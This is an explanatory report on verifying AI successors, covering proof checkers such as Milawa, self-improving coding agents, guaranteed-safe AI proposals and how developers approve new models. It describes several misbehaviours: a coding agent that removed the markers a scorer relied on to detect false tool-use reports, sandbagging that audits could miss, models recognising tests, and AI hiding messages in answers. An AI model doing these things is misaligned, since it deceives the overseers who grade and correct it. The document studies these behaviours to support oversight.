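*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared ways to estimate how often small transformers produce a rare output. Importance sampling draws inputs that make the output more likely, then corrects the estimate for that bias. Extrapolation fits a simple distribution to the model's internal activity and calculates how often that distribution would produce the output. On two models, importance sampling had average errors of 2.2 to 3.3 on the paper's scale, extrapolation had 3.8 to 6.1, and always guessing the same probability had 6.5 and 6.9. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause a failure, so it would probably miss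 a failure that occurs only after a secret phrase.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that extrapolation mainly overestimates the probability of rare events, because it removes correlations from the network's activity and then treats what is left as independent. The paper's alternative divides the route to a rare output into stages. If a tenth of the inputs at each stage reach the next, seven stages give a probability of one in ten million, and no stage requires millions of samples.

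ARC has since turned to theory. It gives the example of an alarm that goes off only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, about three million samples are enough to estimate the alarm's probability at 10⁻¹⁸, whereas direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

The center's matching sampling principle generalizes this. The principle is that for every network architecture, some estimator does at least as well as random sampling with the same computation, if it is given a suitable explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size. With enough time for 1/ε² runs of the network, the estimator's squared error should average at most ε² times the variance of the output. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never relies on untested inputs resembling tested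 ones. The principle can't yet be proved in full because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

This approach has worked in some cases. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, reports estimates that clearly beat sampling for wide networks with random weights. The algorithm passes averages, variances and more complex statistics from layer to layer without running the network on any particular input. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports a method that does about as well as sampling at estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula.

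The center had also hoped that a mechanistic estimator could always beat sampling by enough to keep its total squared error finite. Sampling's squared error after T runs is proportional to 1/T, so its total over T = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports estimators that keep the total finite for random formulas and some other problems. It also reports that an internal OpenAI model found and proved a counterexample to the general conjecture. The counterexample doesn't refute the original principle, which requires only that an estimator match sampling.

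### From random networks to trained ones

Unlike a random network, a successor would have a lot of structure to explain. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls the ability to handle trained networks "clearly essential" for practical use. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, a member of the Alignment Research Center writes that the center doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of turning a network's structure into a usable explanation, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

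An explanation may exist but be hard to find. ARC plans to build it during training, using a second program that records each piece of structure as it appears, and hopes this would take no more computation than the training itself. The record would also give a parent part of the argument that is missing when training produces only weights. Cryptographers have shown, under standard assumptions, that a property can be hidden in some networks so that no efficient test detects it, which limits the verification of designs from an untrusted source.

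Unlike a certificate, the explanation in ARC's main version comes with no check that it is true, and the estimator relies on it anyway. A version with checkable explanations would allow the estimator to use more computation, by a factor equal to the model's number of parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters, that is 400 billion times as much computation, and ARC doesn't expect such an increase to be practical. So the recipient of a handoff would have to trust the program that wrote the explanation, or observe the training as well.

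### Interpretability at the end of 2026

Two leading teams have moved away from seeking the complete understanding that these proofs would need. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully, but this has proven difficult, and the team now favors safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months.

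One reason for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people need tools for reading their internal activity. Researchers have made more progress on translating this activity into text than on explaining it completely. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, though its team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Such a readout can alert an overseer to a bad plan, but a proof that used it would also have to bound the effect of everything the readout leaves out.

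Some researchers are more optimistic about full explanations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes results from the company Goodfire, which found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%, and that most neurons have a single identifiable role. If these results hold widely, explanations could be much shorter than people feared. But 2.9% is an average over a dataset, so the removed activations could still matter a great deal on a few unusual inputs.

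## Systems that have verified themselves or their replacements

Proof checkers and compilers have come closest to a verified handoff, because people can state exactly what these programs should do.

### Milawa's ladder of proof checkers

Milawa is a theorem prover that Jared Davis built at the University of Texas. It starts as a very simple proof checker and then replaces its checker ten times, each time only after the current checker has accepted a proof about the next one (Davis 2009, *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*).

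The first checker, Level 1, accepts only the most primitive steps of a logic about recursive functions. A handoff to a new checker works like this:

1. The user defines the new checker as a function in Milawa's logic.
2. The user submits a proof of the new checker's fidelity. This is the claim that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of some formula, a Level 1 proof of that formula exists.
3. The current checker checks the fidelity proof.
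4. The user gives the command "switch", and from then on Milawa uses the new checker.

Level 2 adds 26 rules, one of which derives "B or A" from "A or B". At Level 1 this takes several steps, which combine "not A or A" with "A or B" to get "B or A". Davis wrote a function that builds this derivation for any A and B, and proved that the result is always a valid Level 1 proof of the right formula. So when Level 2 accepts the shortcut, a Level 1 proof must exist, though Moore explains in *Milawa* that nobody has to generate it. Another of the new rules replaces 126 primitive steps.

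Later levels add larger steps, such as splitting a problem into cases or simplifying a formula with known equations. Level 11 is a full theorem prover, and a single step at that level can apply a sequence of proof strategies.

Davis needed the intermediate levels because a Level 1 proof of Level 11's fidelity would have been far too large to construct. He used the successor, Level 11, to find all the fidelity proofs, including its own, but did not trust it. He translated each proof into a form that the weaker level below could check.

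People still did much of the work. Davis first planned the argument in ACL2, an established theorem prover, using about 11,600 lemmas. He also chose what to add at each level after measuring which kinds of step took up the most space.

### How much shorter the proofs became

Davis compared different levels by building the same proof at each. The proof concerns Milawa's method for evaluating expressions. Its sizes are given in conses, the pairs from which the programming language Lisp builds its data.

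| Level | Steps it adds | Proof size (million conses) | Time to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | primitive rules | over 25,000 when memory ran out | – |
| 2 | simple propositional rules | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 3 | equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 1.5 hours |
| 4 | various supporting rules | 1,117 | 47 minutes |
| 7 | splitting into cases | 222 | 31 minutes |
| 9 | simple rewriting | 129 | 7 minutes |
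| 11 | all strategies | 27 | 3 minutes |

A second proof was small enough to build at Level 1, where it had 3.7 billion conses and took over three hours to check. At Level 11 it had 0.8 million conses and took 13 seconds. The size fell by a factor of about 4,600 and the checking time by a factor of about 900. Checking time fell less because a Level 11 proof is mostly a list of strategies that the checker has to apply again.

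A good definition could shorten a proof as much as a new level could. At Level 6, one fidelity proof kept exceeding 10 billion conses, and one attempt reached 78 billion. Davis then defined a function for a formula that recurred throughout the argument, and the proof shrank to 759 million conses. Extended Frege also gets its strength from giving short names to long formulas.

The full sequence has 13,563 theorems and takes up 8.4 gigabytes. Davis checked it on several computers with different Lisp systems. The checks took between 19 hours and 13 days. Some of the Lisp systems crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof.

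### Milawa down to machine code

Anyone who relied on Milawa in 2009 had to trust that Level 1 was correct and that a Lisp system with many megabytes of source code ran it properly. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, removed most of this trust. They used the proof assistant HOL4 to prove three things:

- Everything that Milawa's logic proves is true.
- Milawa's kernel, 1,700 lines of Lisp that include the Level 1 checker and the "switch" command, follows that logic.
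- Jitawa, a new Lisp system of about 8,200 machine instructions, runs the kernel correctly.

Together these show that, for any input, the program either stops with an error message or prints only true formulas. A program that always stopped with an error would also satisfy this theorem. Davis and Myreen therefore ran the whole ladder on Jitawa. The run took five days, about eight times as long as on a leading unverified Lisp system.

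The proof uncovered two small bugs in Milawa's kernel, although the kernel was deliberately simple and many careful people had read it. One bug let Milawa accept definitions with malformed parameter lists. Davis and Myreen saw no way to derive a false statement from either bug.

The user must still trust HOL4, the computer that ran it, the operating system, and a 200-line C program that starts Jitawa. The HOL4 description of the processor must also match the real chip, and the formal definition of "true" must be the intended one. Milawa and Jitawa together took around four person-years, much less than seL4 took.

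### A compiler that compiled itself

A proof about source code may not hold for the running program if the compiler that translated the code is faulty. CompCert's proof has this gap, because an unverified compiler turns CompCert itself into machine code. In 2014 Ramana Kumar, Magnus Myreen, Michael Norrish and Scott Owens closed the gap for CakeML, a verified compiler for a version of the programming language ML.

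CakeML's developers first defined the compiler as a function in HOL4 and proved that the machine code it produces behaves like the source program, except that it may run out of memory. A second tool translated this function into CakeML source code and proved that the code computes the function. HOL4 then computed the function's output for that source code, one logical inference at a time. This produced a theorem stating that the output is a particular string of bytes. Together, the three theorems prove that running those bytes correctly implements the compiler, subject to the same memory limit.

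Trusting those bytes requires trusting HOL4 and the description of the processor, but no other compiler. The new program computes the same function as the definition it came from, so this is closer to verifying a copy than verifying a more capable successor. If the developers improve the compiler, they have to update its proof.

Candle (2022) is a version of the proof assistant HOL Light built with CakeML. HOL Light's original kernel is only about 400 lines long. Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Thomas Sewell proved in HOL4 that every theorem Candle produces is true, and extended the proof down to machine code. There was already a similar proof for Milawa, but Candle's logic is much more expressive, so its soundness is harder to prove.

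### Why Gödel's theorem allows these proofs

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, none of these systems, if consistent, can prove its own consistency. Milawa's ladder isn't meant to do so. Fidelity means that if Level 11 accepts a proof of P, then Level 1 can prove P, but not that P is true. If Level 1 were inconsistent, the fidelity theorems would still hold and Level 11 would be inconsistent too.

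Every level also accepts the steps of the levels below it, so all eleven prove the same theorems. The higher levels' only advantage is shorter proofs. This design also avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, since no level has to approve a successor with stronger axioms or prove that its own theorems are true.

Proofs of truth need a stronger starting point:

| Result | What it establishes | Where the proof takes place |
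| --- | --- | --- |
| Milawa, Levels 2 to 11 | whatever the new checker accepts has a Level 1 proof | Milawa's own logic |
| Milawa's kernel | whatever it accepts is true | HOL4, which has a stronger logic |
| CakeML | compiled programs behave like their source code | HOL4 |
| Candle | whatever it proves is true | HOL4, with an extra assumption about sets |

Candle and HOL4 use essentially the same logic, so HOL4 can't prove Candle sound without an extra assumption. The proof assumes that a large enough universe of sets exists. According to Davis and Myreen, John Harrison dealt with the same limit in 2006 by adding an axiom to HOL Light's logic and using the stronger logic to prove the original consistent. He also used the original logic to prove the consistency of a version with one axiom removed.

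Benja Fallenstein and Kumar applied this idea to handoffs in 2015. They used HOL4 to check the inference "if P has a proof, then P", which a parent needs before it can trust a successor's proofs. They assumed that a large cardinal exists, a set so big that the sets below it can serve as a model of HOL4's logic. Their software takes a statement P and proves that it means the same inside the model as outside. Anything HOL4 can prove is true in the model, so if P has a proof, P is also true outside the model.

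Löb's theorem doesn't block this because the successor's proof of P can't use the parent's extra assumption. But a successor needs such an assumption too if it is to approve its own successor. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore extended the method to an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, using a variant of parametric polymorphism. Their work addresses whether the parent may trust a proof, but not how hard it is to find one.

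### Checking Lean in Lean

Lean's kernel is written in C++, which is hard to reason about in Lean. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reimplements the kernel in Lean, so people can prove theorems about it. It can check all of Mathlib but is 20% to 50% slower than the original. In 2024 Carneiro had taken only the first steps toward proving it correct. By late 2026 Breitner's con-leche had such a proof.

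If a checker accepts everything Lean can prove, a proof that the checker never accepts a false theorem implies that Lean is consistent. As with Candle, such a proof requires an added assumption.

Such a proof is still useful, because someone who believes Lean's axioms may doubt the code. The Lean bug revealed in September 2026 was a software error, and a proof about con-leche doesn't remove such errors from Lean's C++ kernel.

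### The Gödel machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that switching immediately would bring more expected reward than continuing to search for proofs. The machine described in *Goedel Machines* divides its time between acting and searching for such proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its code, its environment and the reward it should maximize.

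The value of continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better change later. This let Schmidhuber prove that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, relative to what its axioms can prove. The machine may still miss many good changes because it can't prove their benefits. And if the rewritten machine will also act on proofs, Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle again.

A Gödel machine needs a much harder kind of proof than Milawa does. Milawa's kernel requires a proof that the new checker is faithful, but not that it is better. It would even accept a checker that rejected every proof, because such a checker would be safe, though useless. Davis measured how much the new levels helped. A Gödel machine must prove an improvement in advance, so it needs axioms that predict how its environment will respond to the change.

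An AI agent can rarely prove that a change to itself will be beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new tool for running tests. A tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another, and its effect depends on how the underlying model was trained. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no one had found a feasible version of Schmidhuber's machine until language-model agents arrived, and the Darwin Gödel Machine then replaced the proof requirement with tests.

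### Tests instead of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine started with one coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from its archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studied the logs of its test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The system tested the new agent on 10 programming tasks and, if it did well, on more. The archive included every agent that could still edit code.

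These are the results, as shares of tasks solved. SWE-bench consists of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages.

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used during the run | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 19.0% | 59.5% |
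| Polyglot, using the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the gains are large and partly carry over to other models and tasks. The two middle rows for Polyglot also show a weakness of selecting agents by test scores. The best agent scored 38.0% on the tasks the system had used to pick it and 30.7% on the full set, so some of its apparent lead was probably luck.

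Dropping the proof requirement let the system accept changes whose benefits nobody could have derived from axioms, such as making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best one. It also let the system keep agents that performed worse than their parents. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two such agents, and a version of the system that always built on its latest agent did worse.

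Tests do not guarantee any property of the new agent on untested inputs. They also protect only the properties they measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that a system selected only for its benchmark scores could become less safe over many generations. In a side experiment, they scored agents on avoiding false reports of having used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program needed to detect those reports.

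The team therefore relied on other protections, running the agents in isolated environments with time limits and having people monitor the changes. The agents could edit their own tools and workflow, but not the underlying model or the program that tested and selected them. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behavior in the main runs. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

A parent can use both proof and tests to check a successor. It could follow Milawa in requiring a proof of the property that must never fail, such as "this agent can't write outside its folder", and use benchmarks to decide whether the agent is better.

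### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent that scores well is not always good at producing better agents. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues introduced in late 2025, therefore rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarizes their main theorem: under certain assumptions, a system with the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate that value from the descendants it has tested, so the theorem doesn't restore the original Gödel machine's guarantee.

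*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) develops coding agents through "comparative evolution."

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure turned test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) made this procedure part of the code that agents can edit. The new system improved about as much as the original on Polyglot, although its designers hadn't tailored it to programming. It also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Some agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their performance, and these changes helped when the researchers moved the agents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems.

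The team says these experiments don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The underlying models stayed fixed, and in the main experiments the agents couldn't change how the system scored them or chose which ones to develop further. The scoring program has the same role as the kernel in Milawa. An agent that could rewrite the scoring program could raise its own score without getting better.

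## Proposals for verified handoff and what developers do now

Milawa's kernel accepts a new proof checker only if it comes with a proof that the checker is faithful. Some researchers want a similar rule for AI systems that act in the world. A small program would have to check a proof that a powerful AI's decision is safe before the decision takes effect.

### Proposals that rely on proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that the only way to guarantee control of an artificial general intelligence is to build it to provably meet human requirements. They reasoned that an AI's computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions, so people can leave the network unexplained and define precise "guardrails" for its actions instead. The AI would have to prove that each action it recommends stays within the guardrails, just as proof-carrying code requires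 a proof for each program.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues described a more general design with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification, as far as the world model is right.

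The guarantee must be quantitative, but it can be an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The world model can leave out anything that doesn't matter to the specification. Where it is uncertain, it should allow for more possible futures than will occur.

Suppose the world model for a drug pump is that the pump delivers between 95% and 105% of the dose requested, and the specification is that no dose exceeds 10 milligrams. The verifier can then prove that every request of up to 9.5 milligrams is safe, because 105% of 9.5 is just under 10. If a worn pump delivers 120%, a patient whose request was 9.5 milligrams gets 11.4, even though the proof is still valid, because the world model is wrong.

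A gatekeeper is a program that checks each of an AI's actions before allowing it, like the filter that checks a drug pump's doses. It can stay in place when the AI is replaced, so the parent AI has to prove only that its successor cannot bypass the gatekeeper.

### The Safeguarded AI program

The largest test of these ideas is a program run by ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The program started in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and will end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

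The plan changed in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI had advanced so quickly that improving the program's tools made more sense than building specialized AI systems to use them, and the program moved £18 million accordingly. Nora Ammann, who now directs the program, published a revised thesis in May 2026. She adds in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

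By then it had committed all its money for tools but still had some for applications. The thesis presents the main products as goals, including a common language for modeling software, machines and uncertain surroundings, and a database in which many AI agents can store and check proofs at once. Ammann's best example of verified software surviving attack comes from an earlier American program, HACMS, in which components such as seL4 withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a manned helicopter.

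The thesis also proposes using neural networks as certificates. Suppose a controller halves a machine's deviation from its target at every step. The square of the deviation then shrinks to a quarter each time, which proves that the machine settles on the target. For complicated machines, people may not be able to write down a quantity that always shrinks like this, but they can train a network to compute one. A small checker then only has to confirm that the quantity shrinks, so the proof doesn't depend on how the network was trained.

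### Modeling the physical world

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* makes the most detailed case against these proposals. Dickson's basic objection is that proofs are about symbols. Engineers verified that bugs would not cause the Perseverance rover's software to fail on Mars. By one analysis, however, even perfect software would remove only about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission failing.

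Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Getting the starting data would be just as hard, since a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

Ammann replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model has to be correct but not exact. The claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check whether any of its proteins would let it enter a human cell. This test would err on the side of safety by also rejecting some useful gene therapies.

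This reply depends on the model covering every route to harm. Dickson mentions using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human DNA, which a test of cell entry would miss. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing program, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality.

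Ammann's second line of defense is a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler backup system if they disagree. A flow sensor on the worn pump could serve as the monitor. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee doesn't cover errors in the model and a monitor can catch some of them. Hatfield-Dodds's comment that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee is therefore too strong. But a monitor can't help if the first sign of an error is the harm itself.

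In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro suggests avoiding the biology by having a board of experts list the DNA sequences that a synthesis machine may produce. The gatekeeper would only have to check that a requested sequence is on the list. This property is far easier to prove, but the list would block every harmless new sequence until the board approved it.

### Specifying harm

Some kinds of harm have no clear definition. Dickson gives the example of a chatbot that must never misinform anyone. A genuine photo can mislead people when it appears out of context, and the chatbot's developer can't know what a user will do with an answer.

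Ammann largely concedes this point and does not consider the approach promising for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. The approach suits fields with well-understood science, such as power grids and supply chains, where engineers can list the states a system must avoid without defining harm in general.

They can also settle for a weaker requirement. In one design, a gatekeeper lets an advanced controller take any action as long as a simple backup could still make the system safe a couple of steps later. A self-driving car under this rule could take any route at any speed if its ordinary brakes could still stop it in time. The verifier only has to check a short way ahead and doesn't have to explain what the advanced controller is doing.

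A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. Ammann addresses one part of this problem, an AI hiding messages in its answers. If the AI must prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can only give that answer or decline, so it can convey at most one bit of its own. This works for a question like "What is the smallest prime above a million?" but not for a hospital's staff schedule, which may have thousands of equally good solutions, since choosing among 1,024 of them could convey ten bits.

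These replies defend the proposals for machines with a limited job. They offer much less for a general-purpose successor, which would do most of its work in language.

### Proofs about a different machine

Dickson writes that advocates mostly hope to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe calls this inaccurate, because the specification may include probabilities of harm. Martinez Suñe is right about the 2024 framework, but a bound on the probability of harm also depends on the world model.

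Dickson's last objection, which would apply even to a perfect model, is that someone who receives a machine and a proof can't easily tell whether the proof describes that machine. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door. A person using a chatbot over the internet knows even less about the machine running it. Dickson concludes that proofs about deployed systems would require intensive, continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

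In the ARIA thesis, Ammann treats this as an open problem and points to methods for securing supply chains and to zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a claim without revealing private data. Cryptographic proofs of inference already solve part of the problem by showing which weights produced an output, but they can't show that a sensor or motor matches its description.

### Scale and the gatekeeper

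Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a network with only a few billion parameters is far too large for formal tools to verify usefully. Results from the verification competitions support this. Omohundro agrees that direct verification is unlikely to be practical for transformers, so proposes a gatekeeper that checks a proof with each solution. The computation needed for checking depends on the proof, so a successor with a thousand times as many parameters doesn't need a larger gatekeeper.

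People can also ask an AI to write ordinary software, then verify and deploy that software instead of the AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes this idea but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety. Human-readable software is unlikely to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. And a tool that recommends actions becomes an agent as soon as somebody adds a simple loop that carries them out. Omohundro responds that power plants, laboratories and other infrastructure would need their own gatekeepers, so that even if somebody builds such an agent, it can't harm them.

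It is unclear how much of the economy could work this way. The commenter who asked about psychology also asked what share of valuable work has a specification precise enough to check, and no one in the debate has given an estimate.

Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would not help enough with formal verification until it was too late. Dickson did expect AI to be useful for proving, and AI systems now prove famous theorems and verify working software. The doubt was about modeling and specification, where progress has been much less visible. Hatfield-Dodds called the whole agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. One reply was that the 2024 paper was then less than a year old. It is now more than a year old, and Ammann's thesis of May 2026 still describes such demonstrations as something the program intends to produce.

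### How developers approve a new model

Anthropic has published some detail on how it decides that a new model can replace an old one. On September 22, 2026, it released Claude Opus 5.5 as an upgrade to Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the most comprehensive test of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) was an automated audit of its behavior in thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far on this audit.

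A replacement doesn't have to be better in every respect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that the new Sonnet matched or improved on its predecessor on most alignment measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests of agents without the usual extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. Anthropic released the model with safeguards after judging the overall risk acceptable. A verified handoff would instead require the successor to have every property on a specified list.

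Developers use earlier models to help examine later ones. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic's account of a search for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded transcripts of the newer Opus 4.6, and a researcher read those in a random sample that Sonnet had marked as suspicious. The researcher found no explicit sandbagging, but Anthropic warned that this method could easily miss subtle sandbagging if the model never put it into words. This is probably the closest current practice to a parent approving its successor, but a grade isn't a certificate, because confirming it requires judging the transcript again.

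Anthropic also uses interpretability tools to monitor its models' internal activity.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines such evidence into an argument with eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. It rests on four grounds:

- Earlier Anthropic models make such misalignment unlikely.
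- Experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble make it somewhat unlikely.
- The training that these models actually received makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The results of the alignment assessment make it unlikely.

Four moderate reasons can add up to "very unlikely", but only if they don't all fail from the same cause. If a model can tell when it is being tested, the alignment assessment may miss a problem, and the good record of earlier models may be misleading. Anthropic lists models' ability to recognize tests among the report's limitations. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", because of incidents during tests of the models' hacking abilities.

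Anthropic has also tried to make one argument cover several generations of models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which Anthropic extended to future models within a stated scope. The argument resembles a proof by induction, but the step from one model to the next is a judgment that the two are similar enough.

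### What outside reviewers checked

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined several of these decisions. It had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and ran five tasks (METR, 2026). METR evaluated whether the model would greatly speed up AI research and did not try to establish whether it was aligned.

In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a survey with a small sample. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

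None of these published arguments uses a formal proof about a model's behavior. They resemble the safety cases that engineers write for aircraft, with claims, evidence and expert judgment, except that most of the probabilities are in words rather than numbers.

### Whether verification can keep pace

In November, METR published its most thorough study of the pace of AI development. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help competitors.

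Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on an index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analyzing the scores give from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

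Anthropic's September system card reported no sustained doubling due to AI. On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, the company said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

Anthropic announced new models on September 1, 22 and 28, and this new pace leaves less time to check each one. The models doing the research may also be unreleased. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including the latest internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A handoff inside a company can therefore happen well before any public release.

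AI may speed up proof writing more than it speeds up model development. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' effective labor, because training and experiments also need computing power that AI doesn't supply. Cotra roughly estimates that each researcher now gets ten times as much done. Writing a proof needs no training runs, so more of that tenfold gain might carry over to proof writing.

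Other parts of verification are harder to speed up. Suppose a handoff takes 20 weeks of writing proofs and two weeks of human review of the specification. If AI makes proof writing ten times faster, the total falls from 22 weeks to four, but even instant proofs would leave the two weeks of review. Ammann expects people's attention to shift to specifications and their assumptions.

There is no comparable measurement of how fast verification is improving. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped that check midway. Testing shows signs of falling behind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

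### A handoff in a hospital

Suppose an AI system runs a hospital's medicine supply. It orders stock, sets the doses of drug pumps within doctors' prescriptions and answers questions from the staff. A larger model is about to replace it. The old system would need to certify four kinds of claim:

| Subject | Claim | Method available in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runtime code | Every output passes through the gatekeeper, and the stop command works | Proof in Lean or Isabelle, with a verified compiler |
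| Weights | The model that runs is the one the hospital approved | Cryptographic hash, or proofs of inference |
| Tool permissions | The model can't exceed dose limits, overspend or alter its own records | Proof about the gatekeeper and access rules |
| Behavior | The model gives sound advice and doesn't deceive the staff | Tests, audits by earlier models, monitoring |

The runtime code is ordinary software, and current AI systems can write much of the proof. People must review the specification, because a proof that every pump command goes through the gatekeeper doesn't cover a pump that someone forgot to list. The proof also assumes that the processor and the pumps work as described.

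The old system can record a hash of the weights file and prove that the program loading the model rejects any file with a different hash. If the model runs on another company's computers, the hospital can request proofs of inference. With FlashProve, requesting them for a random 1% of outputs would roughly double the cost of running the model. A company that secretly used another model for 300 outputs would then have about a 5% chance of escaping detection.

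Permissions need limits on combinations of actions. A $1,000 limit per order still allows a thousand orders in one day, so the gatekeeper should also track the total. Mistakes with permissions do happen, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists one among the August report's topics, an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A proof can rule out such gaps for the routes the specification covers, however the new model behaves.

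The model's advice to staff has no such proof. If the new model makes no serious error in 3,000 simulated conversations that resemble real use, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. With a million conversations a year, that still allows up to 1,000 serious errors. The estimate is less reliable if the model can recognize a simulation. Debate might help a doctor judge individual recommendations, but it wouldn't certify the model in advance.

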